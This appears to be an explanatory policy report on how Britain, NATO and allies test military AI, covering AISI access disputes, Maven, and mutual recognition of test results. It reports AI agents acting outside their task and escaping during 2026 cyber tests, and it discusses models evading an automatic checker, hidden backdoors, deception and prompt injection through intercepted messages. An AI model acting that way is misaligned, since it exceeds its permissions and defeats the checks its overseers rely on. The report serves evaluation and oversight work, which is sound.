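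These results also go out of date quickly. In May 2026, AISI reported that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. At that rate, it grows about fivefold in a year and 28-fold in two years, which is how long the MOD allows between reviews of its directive. The newest models were well above that trend. The brigade might connect its assistant to a network because the model isn't good enough at hacking to do damage there. That might no longer be true after the next upgrade, even if the new version's plans are no better than the old one's.

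In August 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted outside their task. It stopped the relevant work and investigated. Narayan told Parliament that AISI has since begun to restrict internet access more tightly, monitor evaluations as they run and isolate the models better, with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. On 1 October, AISI published an update on these changes and the work still to do.

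The MOD would need similar precautions before it tests agents, which are AI systems that use digital tools to carry out long tasks on their own. Its testers are used to models that can't affect anything outside the test, such as those that detect lorries in pictures. An agent with a network connection can do real damage during testing.

### What came of the link with Dstl

In February 2025 the UK government gave AISI its present name and announced that the institute would work with Dstl to assess the risks of frontier AI. The government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives no further details of this partnership.

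Ten days later, Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, described it more narrowly. In a letter to the chair of a Commons committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that AISI's scientists were working closely with Dstl to assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of advanced AI. Dual-use knowledge has both peaceful and military applications. For example, the chemistry behind some pesticides is close to that behind nerve agents. Dstl is a natural partner because it has long studied chemical and biological weapons to defend against them. But this work helps to establish what a terrorist could do with a model rather than whether a brigade could rely on one.

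*AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition*, from the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, interpreted the partnership as a sign that the government was turning to the use of frontier AI in defence. It also warned that the models' own cyber vulnerabilities could threaten national security. Kyle's letter gives little support to that view of the partnership, since the letter is about assessing dangers. The view gets somewhat more support from the MOD leaders' promise in June 2026 of joint work on evaluating suppliers' models, which would bring AISI much closer to decisions about what the armed forces use.

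Sims, writing in *Security Matters* magazine, also lists both Dstl and AISI as partners in the Laboratory for AI Security Research. It is unclear what tests the two have carried out together since 2025. They would have good reason to keep some results secret, because a detailed account of how a model helped design a weapon could help someone else do the same. They could more safely publish a method, such as how to adapt AISI's jailbreaking tests when the user is a soldier with a legitimate reason to ask about explosives.

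### NATO's Maven system

NATO already uses a system that contains language models. In March 2025, its Communications and Information Agency (NCIA) bought Maven Smart System NATO from the American company Palantir for Allied Command Operations, the part of NATO that runs its military operations. The system combines data from many sources and helps staff with intelligence, targeting, planning and decisions. According to NCIA's *NATO acquires AI-enabled warfighting system* (2025), the purchase took six months from outlining the requirement to acquiring the system, making it one of the fastest in NATO's history.

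In that announcement, NCIA promises that commanders can use AI "safely and securely" but doesn't describe any tests that support this or name the language models the system uses. NCIA expected staff to start using the system within 30 days, by mid-May 2025. They first used it in an exercise that month. In *The Joint Warfare Centre Trains to Integrate Maven Smart System* (2025), published by NATO's Joint Warfare Centre, the officer in charge of introducing Maven at NATO's military headquarters called a later exercise, STEADFAST DUEL 2025, the command's "first real test" of the technology.

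A big exercise is a good way to validate such a system. STEADFAST DUEL was to train three of NATO's joint force commands at once, and more than 100 people had attended a Maven training event beforehand. Staff under pressure will soon discover if a screen is confusing or a summary arrives too late. An exercise is much worse at measuring how often the AI is wrong. Suppose officers check 60 of its summaries against the original reports and find no serious mistake. They can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 5% of summaries contain one, and in a real war the staff might read 60 summaries in a morning.

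An exercise also does not replace a frontier evaluation. It would show whether the language model obeys an instruction hidden in an intercepted message only if the organisers had planted one. Even then, it would test one attack, whereas AISI's testers would try hundreds and keep changing the ones that nearly worked.

NATO's military headquarters also plans to use Maven to speed up the adoption of "new, emerging AI models". This makes it hard to say what a successful test of Maven covers. If NATO replaced the language model in September, the exercise results from May would still show that officers understand the screens, but would no longer show that the summaries are accurate. NATO could record which model version produced each result and rerun a fixed set of tests whenever it changes a model.

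Some senior officers are cautious. "We are at the foothills of understanding what it can do for us," Vice Admiral Morley said of Maven, according to the defence publisher Janes. He also wanted NATO to be careful about how data enter and leave the system.

The MOD's directive doesn't list the models its forces use for military work. Any such list would soon be out of date if the Arondite contract makes models as easy to swap as the government hopes. Each swap would raise the same question as a new model in Maven.

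### Access that depends on Washington

British testers need access to a model to evaluate it, and the US government has shown that it can influence who gets the leading American ones. In June 2026 a presidential order created a voluntary scheme that lets developers give US national security agencies access to their most cyber-capable models before release. The review lasts up to 30 days and gives the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026).

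On 12 June the US Commerce Department used a stronger power, export controls, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until 1 July. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) describes the episode. If the brigade's planning assistant had run on one of those models, the planners could have lost it for 19 days. They could have switched to another company's model, but the test results on 300 planning problems would have been for the old one.

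*The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by mid-July the US administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

The dispute came up around NATO's summit in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had found vulnerabilities in classified US systems within hours during a government test, and European allies wanted it for their own cyber defence. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only a few countries, including the UK, were initially allowed to evaluate it. The US had alternated between export controls and wider access for allies through a programme called Project Glasswing. Stanciuc expected the summit to barely mention the issue officially. The leaders declared that they were adopting powerful models, but unequal access makes this easier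 for some countries than for others.

The argument for American caution is reasonable. A model that can find holes in classified networks is dangerous if someone steals or misuses it, and every additional user adds to that risk. Estonia's cyber ambassador, Helen Popp, argued for sharing, telling Politico that allies can have every capability available to their adversaries if they move first. Her argument is particularly strong for NATO because allies share networks, so a hole that one member can't find may let an attacker reach the others.

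Britain's favoured position proved fragile. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. It wanted American systems to be secure before partners got the models, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies". *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model to AISI, so the trouble seems to have begun before the request became public.

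The administration reversed its decision in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) puts the interruption at 17 days. If AISI gets about as long with a new model before release as US agencies do, that is more than half of its testing time. On 12 October, Narayan confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models after work with the developers and the US government, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

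### Would European models solve the problem?

In November 2026 the Estonian think tank ICDS (2026) argued that European allies must be able to use AI, especially advanced models, in defence without the United States. It thinks armed forces will need such models to coordinate attacks with cyber operations and other measures across land, sea, air, space and cyberspace. It therefore wants European countries to build an entire AI industry of their own and to introduce military AI faster but still safely.

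ICDS is worried about standards as well as supply. NATO members had agreed on common principles for military AI, and Europeans assumed that the American weapons they bought would continue to meet them. ICDS thinks the US has since dropped many of the concerns behind NATO's AI strategy. It cites a presidential memorandum that calls for faster military adoption of frontier AI and a new Pentagon strategy that prioritises speed. If ICDS is right, European buyers can no longer assume that an American supplier's tests cover what NATO's principles require. They probably shouldn't have assumed this anyway, because the principles don't specify what result a system needs to pass a test.

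A European model would make some tests much easier. A government could require access to the training data and model weights in the funding agreement, and no foreign government could cut off its testers' access. But owning the model wouldn't make it dependable, because a European planning assistant could invent bridges as readily as an American one. A European model might also be less capable, and building a frontier model is very expensive, which could leave governments with less money for testing or ammunition.

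Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a cheaper way to avoid being cut off. The AI Security Institute found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the gap was mostly six to ten months. A half-year lag may not matter much for drafting courses of action. But both models come from Chinese developers, and the MOD would have to consider whether someone had planted a backdoor. It makes more sense for the MOD to use such models to practise its test methods than to plan a real river crossing.

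### Should Britain have a legal right to test?

AISI has no legal power to demand access to a model. It relies on goodwill and on the government's agreements with companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Cohere, which include commitments to work with the institute. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that a committee of MPs found in 2024 that AISI had been unable to get some developers' models for testing before release.

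On 18 November 2026 another Commons committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in Britain's approach to AI safety, including the lack of statutory powers for access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the committee's report, says voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that AISI sees models before release, that companies disclose incidents, or that anyone acts when AISI and a company disagree about whether a model is safe. Britain also has no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to stop a model's deployment. The committee also wants developers to have a legal duty to prevent harm.

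The government's position has moved, though not as far as the committee would like. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied that expert regulators should regulate most AI at the point of use. For military AI, that largely means the MOD overseeing itself. In October 2026, Narayan promised to "legislate wherever necessary". On 30 November, twelve days after the committee's report, the prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked companies to be transparent and offered them independent evaluation by AISI (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). Companies can decline the evaluation. Burnham also wants an international agreement that lets independent experts check how developers manage risks.

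A British law would help most with companies that are reluctant but free to cooperate, and much less in a repeat of September 2026. The committee notes that firms in the US and China, outside British jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. If British law required Anthropic to hand over a model and the White House asked it not to, the company could delay selling the model in Britain, which would leave the armed forces with neither the evaluation nor the model.

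The MOD doesn't have to wait for a law. As a customer, it could refuse to buy a frontier model unless the supplier gives AISI and the MOD's own testers access to each new version. Its directive currently only recommends considering such access. A contract can't force a supplier to defy its own government either, but it could at least require the supplier to give notice and keep the last tested version running.

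Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI could depend less on early access if it set requirements for British companies that test AI for critical uses. The national accreditation body could certify the companies that meet them. This would suit the MOD, which is short of qualified staff and has no certification scheme to help it choose outside testers. The companies would still need access, but they could do much of their work after release, when any paying customer can use the models.

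### Testing the model or the whole system

Some of this effort to get early access may be misplaced. There is a good case for the MOD spending most of its money on testing whole systems in use, whatever model is inside. The directive already tells teams to judge AI within the system around it.

With the planning assistant, the outcome depends on its connections, the checks on its drafts and the people involved, and a test of the model alone covers none of these. The model's skill at hacking hardly matters if it has no connection to the network that carries orders and a planner checks every draft. But if its drafts go straight to uncrewed vehicles, even a model with spotless evaluation results could send them into a river. The MOD can also test a whole system with an ordinary customer's access, without asking the US government.

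The incidents of summer 2026 give this view some support. Narayan told Parliament that existing security measures and comprehensive monitoring "would have almost certainly prevented these incidents". All the incidents happened in testing or development, in some cases with safeguards deliberately reduced. The failure was partly in the controls around the models. But Narayan also said that the organisations affected had met their countries' cyber security standards, so those standards were not enough once an agent got out.

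The argument for the whole system becomes weaker when the model can defeat the checks around it. Suppose the assistant produces a seriously dangerous draft once in 1,000 times, and an automatic checker catches 99% of these. If the two fail independently, one draft in 100,000 is dangerous and gets through. Ten brigades that each ask for 30 drafts a week would receive a dangerous one about every six years. But if the model can word a bad plan so that the checker accepts it, perhaps because the checker is a copy of the same model, they could receive more than one a month.

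It would be hard to tell these cases apart in advance with system tests. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one draft in 100,000 is dangerous, the team would need about 300,000 drafts without a failure, and no brigade has enough planners to review that many. A frontier evaluator can test the dangerous ability directly, by instructing the model to get a bad plan past the checker and counting how often it succeeds. If the model fails in all of 1,000 attempts, the MOD has much better grounds for relying on the checker, provided that the model was really trying.

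The amount of frontier evaluation a system needs therefore depends on what the model is allowed to do. If an assistant only writes drafts on an isolated computer, the MOD could reasonably put nearly all its effort into tests with planners. Before the MOD lets the same assistant send orders, run programs or supervise another AI, it needs to find out what the model could do with those permissions, and exercises are poorly suited to that.

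## Can one ally rely on another's test results?

One ally can use another's test results as evidence, but no public agreement lets it accept them in place of its own assessment of military AI. British rules require the Ministry of Defence (MOD) to satisfy itself that foreign AI meets British policy. For ordinary equipment, NATO countries already check suppliers on each other's behalf, and parts of that arrangement could work for AI.

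### Four degrees of common ground

Suppose Norway has tested a model that finds lorries in drone pictures, and a British brigade about to deploy there wants to use it. (The figures in this and later examples are invented.) How much the Norwegian tests help depends on what the two countries share.

| What they share | What the British brigade gains | Public record for military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Principles | Norway agrees that the model needs testing | In place since NATO adopted its six principles in 2021 |
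| Test methods | A Norwegian score means the same as a British one | Agreed for counter-drone systems, but not for AI models in general |
| Evidence | Norway's results, including the failures | Britain, Australia and the US have shared data and models in trials, but don't appear to have published test results |
| Mutual recognition | Norway's certificate replaces British tests | No public example |

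The brigade can't tell from shared principles whether a model that finds 93% of lorries is good enough. The agreement behind those principles may also be weakening. It depended on American leadership, according to ICDS's *Europeanising NATO* (2026), and differences between the US and Europe are now particularly visible in arms control.

Without shared methods, two countries can test the same model on the same pictures and get different scores. Norway might count a lorry as found if the model marks any part of it, while Britain might require the mark to cover at least half of it. The model could then find 930 of 1,000 lorries under the Norwegian rule and 850 under the British one.

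Sharing test results can save a lot of work. Suppose Britain, Norway and Canada each test the same version of the model on 100 pictures, chosen at random from the places where their own forces will use it, and see no mistakes. From its own test, each country can say with 95% confidence only that its failure rate is below about 3%. Their combined 300 pictures support an average failure rate below 1%. But the model could fail on nearly 3% of Norwegian pictures and never fail elsewhere, so a brigade going to Norway needs to see each country's results separately.

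Mutual recognition saves the most work, but it loses the benefit of independent checks. Suppose a model contains a backdoor that any one country's testers have a 50% chance of finding. If Norway tests the model and everyone else accepts its certificate, the chance of finding the backdoor stays at 50%. If three countries test it independently and share their findings, the chance rises to about 88%, or somewhat less if they all use similar methods. Recognition might be sensible for a model that draws an analyst's attention to a road, but it would be risky for a model that guides weapons.

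### British rules on allied AI

The UK Ministry of Defence is stricter about the AI it receives from allies than about the AI it gives them (directive JSP 936, paragraphs 109 to 114).

When Britain uses foreign AI or related data, the Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) "must" be satisfied that it meets the MOD's 2022 policy on ambitious, safe and responsible AI. Lower-level staff can do the checking. The rule still applies if British developers train the model further. The process has to include a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance, but it's unclear whether the foreign developer or the British team should write it.

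When Britain shares its own AI, in a coalition or as an export, the RAISO "should" be satisfied "as far as possible" that the partner will use it in line with the same policy. This softer wording is realistic, because the MOD controls what its own forces use but can't supervise a foreign headquarters. But the MOD warns that partners may use British AI in ways incompatible with UK policy. For example, an ally could buy a British lorry detector to help analysts and later connect it to a weapon.

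The MOD can use Norwegian evidence despite the word "must", because the RAISO has to reach a conclusion but British testers don't have to produce every result behind it. The RAISO could accept Norway's picture tests after checking the version, the conditions and the failures. British staff could then concentrate on what Norway had no reason to test, such as whether the model works with the British drone's camera and whether British analysts understand its alerts. A certificate without results would be much less useful, because it wouldn't show whether the tests covered anything British policy requires.

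The MOD doesn't grant automatic recognition even among its own organisations. When AI moves from one to another, the receiving organisation's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it, so it would be odd to require less for a model from abroad.

Such caution creates a lot of repeated work if every country does the same. If all 32 NATO members had a rule like Britain's, a Norwegian model that the whole alliance wanted to use would need 31 further national assessments. Full mutual recognition would make these unnecessary, while sharing evidence would still leave all 31 to do but could make each one much shorter. In its paragraphs on allied AI, the MOD doesn't tell British teams to give partners their test results, but it does require every model developed for real-world use to come with the information people need to judge its risks.

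The MOD also applies British law and ethics to any AI it uses abroad, and the system should be compatible with the host country's legal and ethical considerations as far as is reasonably practicable. A Norwegian assessment would be especially helpful here, since Norwegian officials know their own law better than a British team does.

The rules are least clear when an ally shares only its AI's output. Suppose the Norwegians run the model themselves and send the brigade a list of lorry positions. If the list counts as "related data", a RAISO would have to be satisfied about every allied system whose results reach a British headquarters, which looks unmanageable in a coalition. If it doesn't, a model that nobody in Britain has assessed could influence where a British patrol goes. The allies could reduce the problem by labelling each list with the model's version and known error rate in similar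 conditions.

These rules may change. The MOD calls ethical and technical interoperability with its partners "a live discussion" and expects international work, including NATO's unfinished certification standard, to inform later versions.

### How NATO countries check each other's suppliers

Under an agreement called STANAG 4107, one NATO country checks a supplier on its own territory at another's request. The current text, NATO's *STANAG 4107* (2025), is the fourteenth edition. The agreement provides for less than mutual recognition, although its title refers to "mutual acceptance of government quality assurance".

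Suppose the MOD orders 40 uncrewed vehicles from an Estonian company, and its risk assessment shows that nobody will be able to inspect the welds inside the hull after delivery. NATO members are meant to ask each other for help only in cases like this, where the buyer can't properly verify quality on receipt and considers a check at the source essential. The MOD sends Estonia's quality authority a request with a copy of the contract, a description of the risks and the contract's NATO quality requirements.

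Estonia can accept all or part of the request, or reject it. If it accepts, its representative plans the checks, watches some of the welding and keeps records. The representative must warn the MOD immediately if a major deficiency stops the work, and must send a closure report. Estonia normally does this without charge. It isn't liable if a weld later cracks, but it must help to investigate. The company remains responsible for meeting the contract.

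The process is meant to give the buyer confidence that the supplier's own quality checks work. The representative doesn't accept the vehicles on Britain's behalf. AQAP-2070, NATO's guide to the process, expressly excludes acceptance and any product certification, such as a certificate of airworthiness (NATO, 2025).

This division of labour would suit JSP 936, because a British officer would still make the decision. The agreement covers all kinds of defence products, including services, so it does not rule out AI. The factors in NATO's advice on choosing quality requirements include whether the supplier still has to develop software and whether the product will change during its life. If the British contract required it, an Estonian representative could check that the company had kept its test pictures separate from its training pictures, recorded its failed tests and delivered the version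 it had tested.

The representative would find it harder to judge how well the model works, because AI testing lacks several things the agreement depends on, including a common set of requirements. NATO has published quality requirements that buyers can put straight into a contract, but no equivalent for the performance of AI models. The Estonian representative would have to rely on whatever the British contract specified about error rates and test conditions, which might be very little.

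Staffing is another problem. Members must train their representatives and validate their skills, and NATO keeps a list of the national authorities that receive requests. In Britain, requests go to the MOD's Quality Assurance Field Force in Bristol. There is no comparable public list for AI testing, and the MOD's RAISOs report a shortage of qualified people. Free help would also be harder to offer, because a factory visit takes a few days of someone's time, while taking and labelling 30,000 pictures could be very expensive. The agreement allows countries to negotiate charges when costs are unusually high, but such costs could be normal for AI testing.

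Finally, unlike a sound weld, a model that has passed its tests may change when the company updates its software. Estonia would need to repeat some of its checks throughout the contract, and the company would have to tell both governments about every update.

NATO reserves the service for its members and agencies, so Australia can't use it, but NATO recommends the same process as a basis for arrangements with other countries. DFARS's *246.406 Foreign governments* (2025), an American procurement rule, also provides for reciprocal quality assurance under agreements with individual countries. The US has ratified STANAG 4107, with some reservations.

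### Where allies already work together

| Channel | Members | Main public output | Does defence take part? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUKUS | Australia, the UK and the US | Trials of shared AI on drones, vehicles and aircraft | Yes |
| Five Eyes | Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US | Work on compatible digital systems, but no known public method for testing military AI | Yes |
| European Defence Agency | EU countries | A white paper on trustworthy military AI | Yes |
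| Summits on responsible military AI | Governments inside and outside NATO | Non-binding statements | Yes |
| Network of AI institutes | Nine countries and the EU | Guidance on evaluation, and joint tests | Not as a member |

AUKUS, the defence partnership between Australia, the UK and the US, has gone furthest in sharing AI itself. In April 2023 the three countries held a trial at Upavon in England, the first use of their jointly developed AI on coalition autonomous systems under the partnership's technology programme, Pillar 2, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023). The teams updated the models during flight to recognise new targets, and the partners shared the data and the models, Janes reported.

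In a trial in the United States the following year, several drones from each country flew in the same airspace. A joint team retrained the AI and installed it on the aircraft, according to the British government's announcement, *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* (2024). The team worked on models that detect targets for simulated strikes. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that the partners no longer trained their AI on a solely American basis. This should help Britain, because a model trained only on one country's operations may do badly in another's.

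Later work extended to submarines. The partners installed algorithms on an Australian patrol aircraft to analyse data from all three countries' sonobuoys, which are floating devices that listen underwater, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Capability achievements*. Singsit (2026) reports in *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California* that in October 2026 they were testing autonomous and crewed systems together off Southern California.

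These trials are good evidence that the three countries can run each other's models, but weaker evidence that one country can rely on another's tests, because all three had people there to see what went wrong. There is no public account of a more revealing case, in which American developers retrain a model alone and the British Army decides from their results whether to fly it.

The AUKUS partners have at least agreed to do the necessary work. Their project agreement on AI includes evaluating and improving the dependability of autonomous systems, according to Pollard's *AUKUS* (2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* (2026), by the Australian think tank ASPI, concludes that Pillar 2 has set up important mechanisms for cooperation and experiments but will be judged by whether it delivers.

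Much less is public about Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership that adds Canada and New Zealand to the AUKUS three. The five countries' defence scientists work together through The Technical Cooperation Program. Chochtoulas and Nayyar (2026), in *The JAPCC AI Handbook*, mention a communications board where Nayyar worked until 2024 on making the five countries' digital systems compatible. That work is useful because a British headquarters has to be able to open a Canadian test record before using it. But the five countries don't appear to have published a joint method for testing military AI.

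The most formal shared text in Europe is the European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (May 2025), a 106-page white paper that EU defence ministries approved in December 2024. It covers definitions, law, requirements and military scenarios, and an annex lists the standards and regulations it draws on. If Germany and Poland both tested a model against the same standard, their results would be easier to compare. However, Britain has no vote in the agency, and a list of standards doesn't provide test images or a pass mark.

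Since 2023, summits on responsible AI in the military domain, including those in The Hague and Seoul, have brought together governments from well beyond NATO. They can establish what governments think is acceptable, which matters if Britain ever fights alongside a country outside NATO. But they produce statements of principle, which a British RAISO can't use to decide whether to trust a Norwegian test score.

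The civilian institutes have made more progress on methods. Their group, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dates from 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. In July 2026 they met in Seoul and completed their first guidance on best practice in evaluation, as described in AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). They have also run joint tests, in which institutes from several countries evaluate the same models.

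Military AI needs joint tests because they show whether two teams get the same answer and, if not, why. All three AUKUS countries belong to the network, but only four of NATO's 32 members have their own seat. Companies and civil society groups joined the Seoul meeting, but AISI doesn't mention defence ministries. Military testers could still copy the network's methods for checking safeguards or evaluating agents, and add their own images and planning problems.

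Allies that rely on each other's test results would also face unsolved problems in AI evaluation. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports widespread questions about the science of evaluation and the independence of the evaluators. Access to a model also does not guarantee useful results, a point made in the title of Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). An ally with full access to a frontier model might test its safeguards only in English and miss a weakness that appears in Russian. Britain would need to know what the ally tested, as well as what it found, before relying on the result.

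### What stops allies sharing results

Test data can be more secret than the model. For example, British pictures of a rare missile launcher show what British sensors can see and where those sensors have been. STANAG 4107 doesn't solve this problem, because countries can exchange classified information only under their existing procedures with each other. NATO's partners also need an arrangement for exchanging it, such as the one NATO concluded with Moldova in November (NATO, 2026).

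That month, Admiral Pierre Vandier, who leads NATO's work on transforming its forces, reportedly said that outdated security policies limit the sharing of classified information and hold back NATO's use of AI. The report comes from Sputnik's *NATO's Military AI Hindered by Outdated Security Rules* (2026), which credits a publication called Rapporteur. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet with an interest in making NATO look ineffective, so the remarks need confirmation from a more reliable source.

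Allies can avoid part of the problem by moving the model instead of the pictures. Norway could send its model to a secure British computer, where British testers would run it on secret pictures and return only the scores. Separate scores for snow and dusk would be more useful to Norway than a single total, but they would reveal more about what the British pictures contain. Norway would also have to trust Britain with the model.

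Legal differences can change what counts as a mistake. Britain has given up cluster munitions by treaty, but the United States hasn't. Suppose American umpires examine 300 draft plans from an AI planning assistant and find serious flaws in 24, or 8%. Another 15 plans depend on cluster munitions but are otherwise sound. British umpires would have to reject those too, which would raise the rate to 13%. The 8% figure alone would mislead the MOD, but British umpires could do their own count if the Americans shared the plans.

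Chochtoulas and Nayyar, writing for a NATO-accredited centre, stress that human commanders remain responsible for complying with humanitarian law, NATO's principles and national law. A British commander therefore couldn't use an American test result to excuse an unlawful plan.

Companies have their own reasons for secrecy. A supplier might let Norway test its model but forbid Norway to pass on the results, because one poor score could cost it sales in several countries. Before signing a contract, buyers could insist on permission to share results with named allies. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends finding other ways to understand a system well enough when security or intellectual property prevents full visibility. Britain could, for example, test the lorry detector through an interface that keeps the model hidden.

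Frequent model updates may be the hardest obstacle. The AUKUS teams were proud of updating models in flight, and a force that can retrain its drones to recognise a new vehicle within hours has an advantage. But updates make earlier test results less reliable, and there are more updates when allies share a model. If three countries each retrain it once a month, they create 36 versions a year instead of 12. Chochtoulas and Nayyar also list certification as a particular challenge for adaptive systems. As a practical compromise, allies could share a fixed set of regression tests that runs automatically after every update, and test on new pictures only after larger changes.

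### Is shared testing worth funding when people disagree about the risk?

People who disagree about whether advanced AI could cause a catastrophe might still agree to pay for shared testing. Chochtoulas and Nayyar consider artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities) theoretical and irrelevant to current operational planning. The AI Security Institute, by contrast, has warned the prime minister about much more capable systems.

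Even people who think a catastrophe very unlikely have reason to support shared testing. Ten allies that share 30,000 labelled pictures pay for them once instead of ten times, and their drones are less likely to mistake a friendly lorry for an enemy one. For people who think a catastrophe likely, a further benefit is that testers in several countries can compare what they find in frontier models and warn each other quickly.

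One objection is that reliability tests may speed up deployment without making a catastrophe any less likely. A test of whether a planning assistant accounts for the tanks' fuel doesn't show whether it would deceive its users. The MOD gives this objection some support in paragraph 109 of JSP 936, where it argues that processes which build trust between allies "help to eliminate uncertainty and hesitancy" and let decision-makers "move faster". Eliminating hesitancy is a drawback if the hesitancy is justified.

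If the objection is right, the two people should no longer agree. Suppose a testing programme brings £20 million in ordinary benefits after its costs, but also leads armed forces to adopt powerful models sooner, which raises the chance of a £1 trillion catastrophe by a thousandth of its original value. Someone who puts the original chance at 1% would expect £10 million of extra harm and should support the programme, while someone who puts it at 10% would expect £100 million and should oppose it. The expected harm equals the benefit at 2%. But if the programme lowers the chance of catastrophe or leaves it unchanged, both people should support it.

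Supporters can reply that armed forces are adopting these models anyway, as NATO's leaders said in Ankara in July 2026. Cancelling shared tests would therefore probably reduce testing without restraining deployment. Shared tests can also slow deployment, because a serious fault that one country finds could make ten others stop.

This reply is convincing for narrow systems. Getting a better lorry detector into service a year earlier has almost no effect on whether advanced AI causes a catastrophe. The reply is much less convincing for a frontier model that can send orders or run programs. A good reliability score might persuade commanders to give such a model more authority, although the score doesn't show what the model would do with that authority.

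The allies could answer most of the objection by spending part of the money on tests for dangerous abilities and hidden behaviour, and by agreeing in advance which results would delay deployment. For example, they could agree not to connect a planning assistant to the network that carries orders if it gets even one dangerous plan past the automatic checker in 1,000 attempts. Shared testing is a good use of money on either view of the risk if the allies make such a commitment. Otherwise, people who think a catastrophe is likely would have good reason to spend the money elsewhere.
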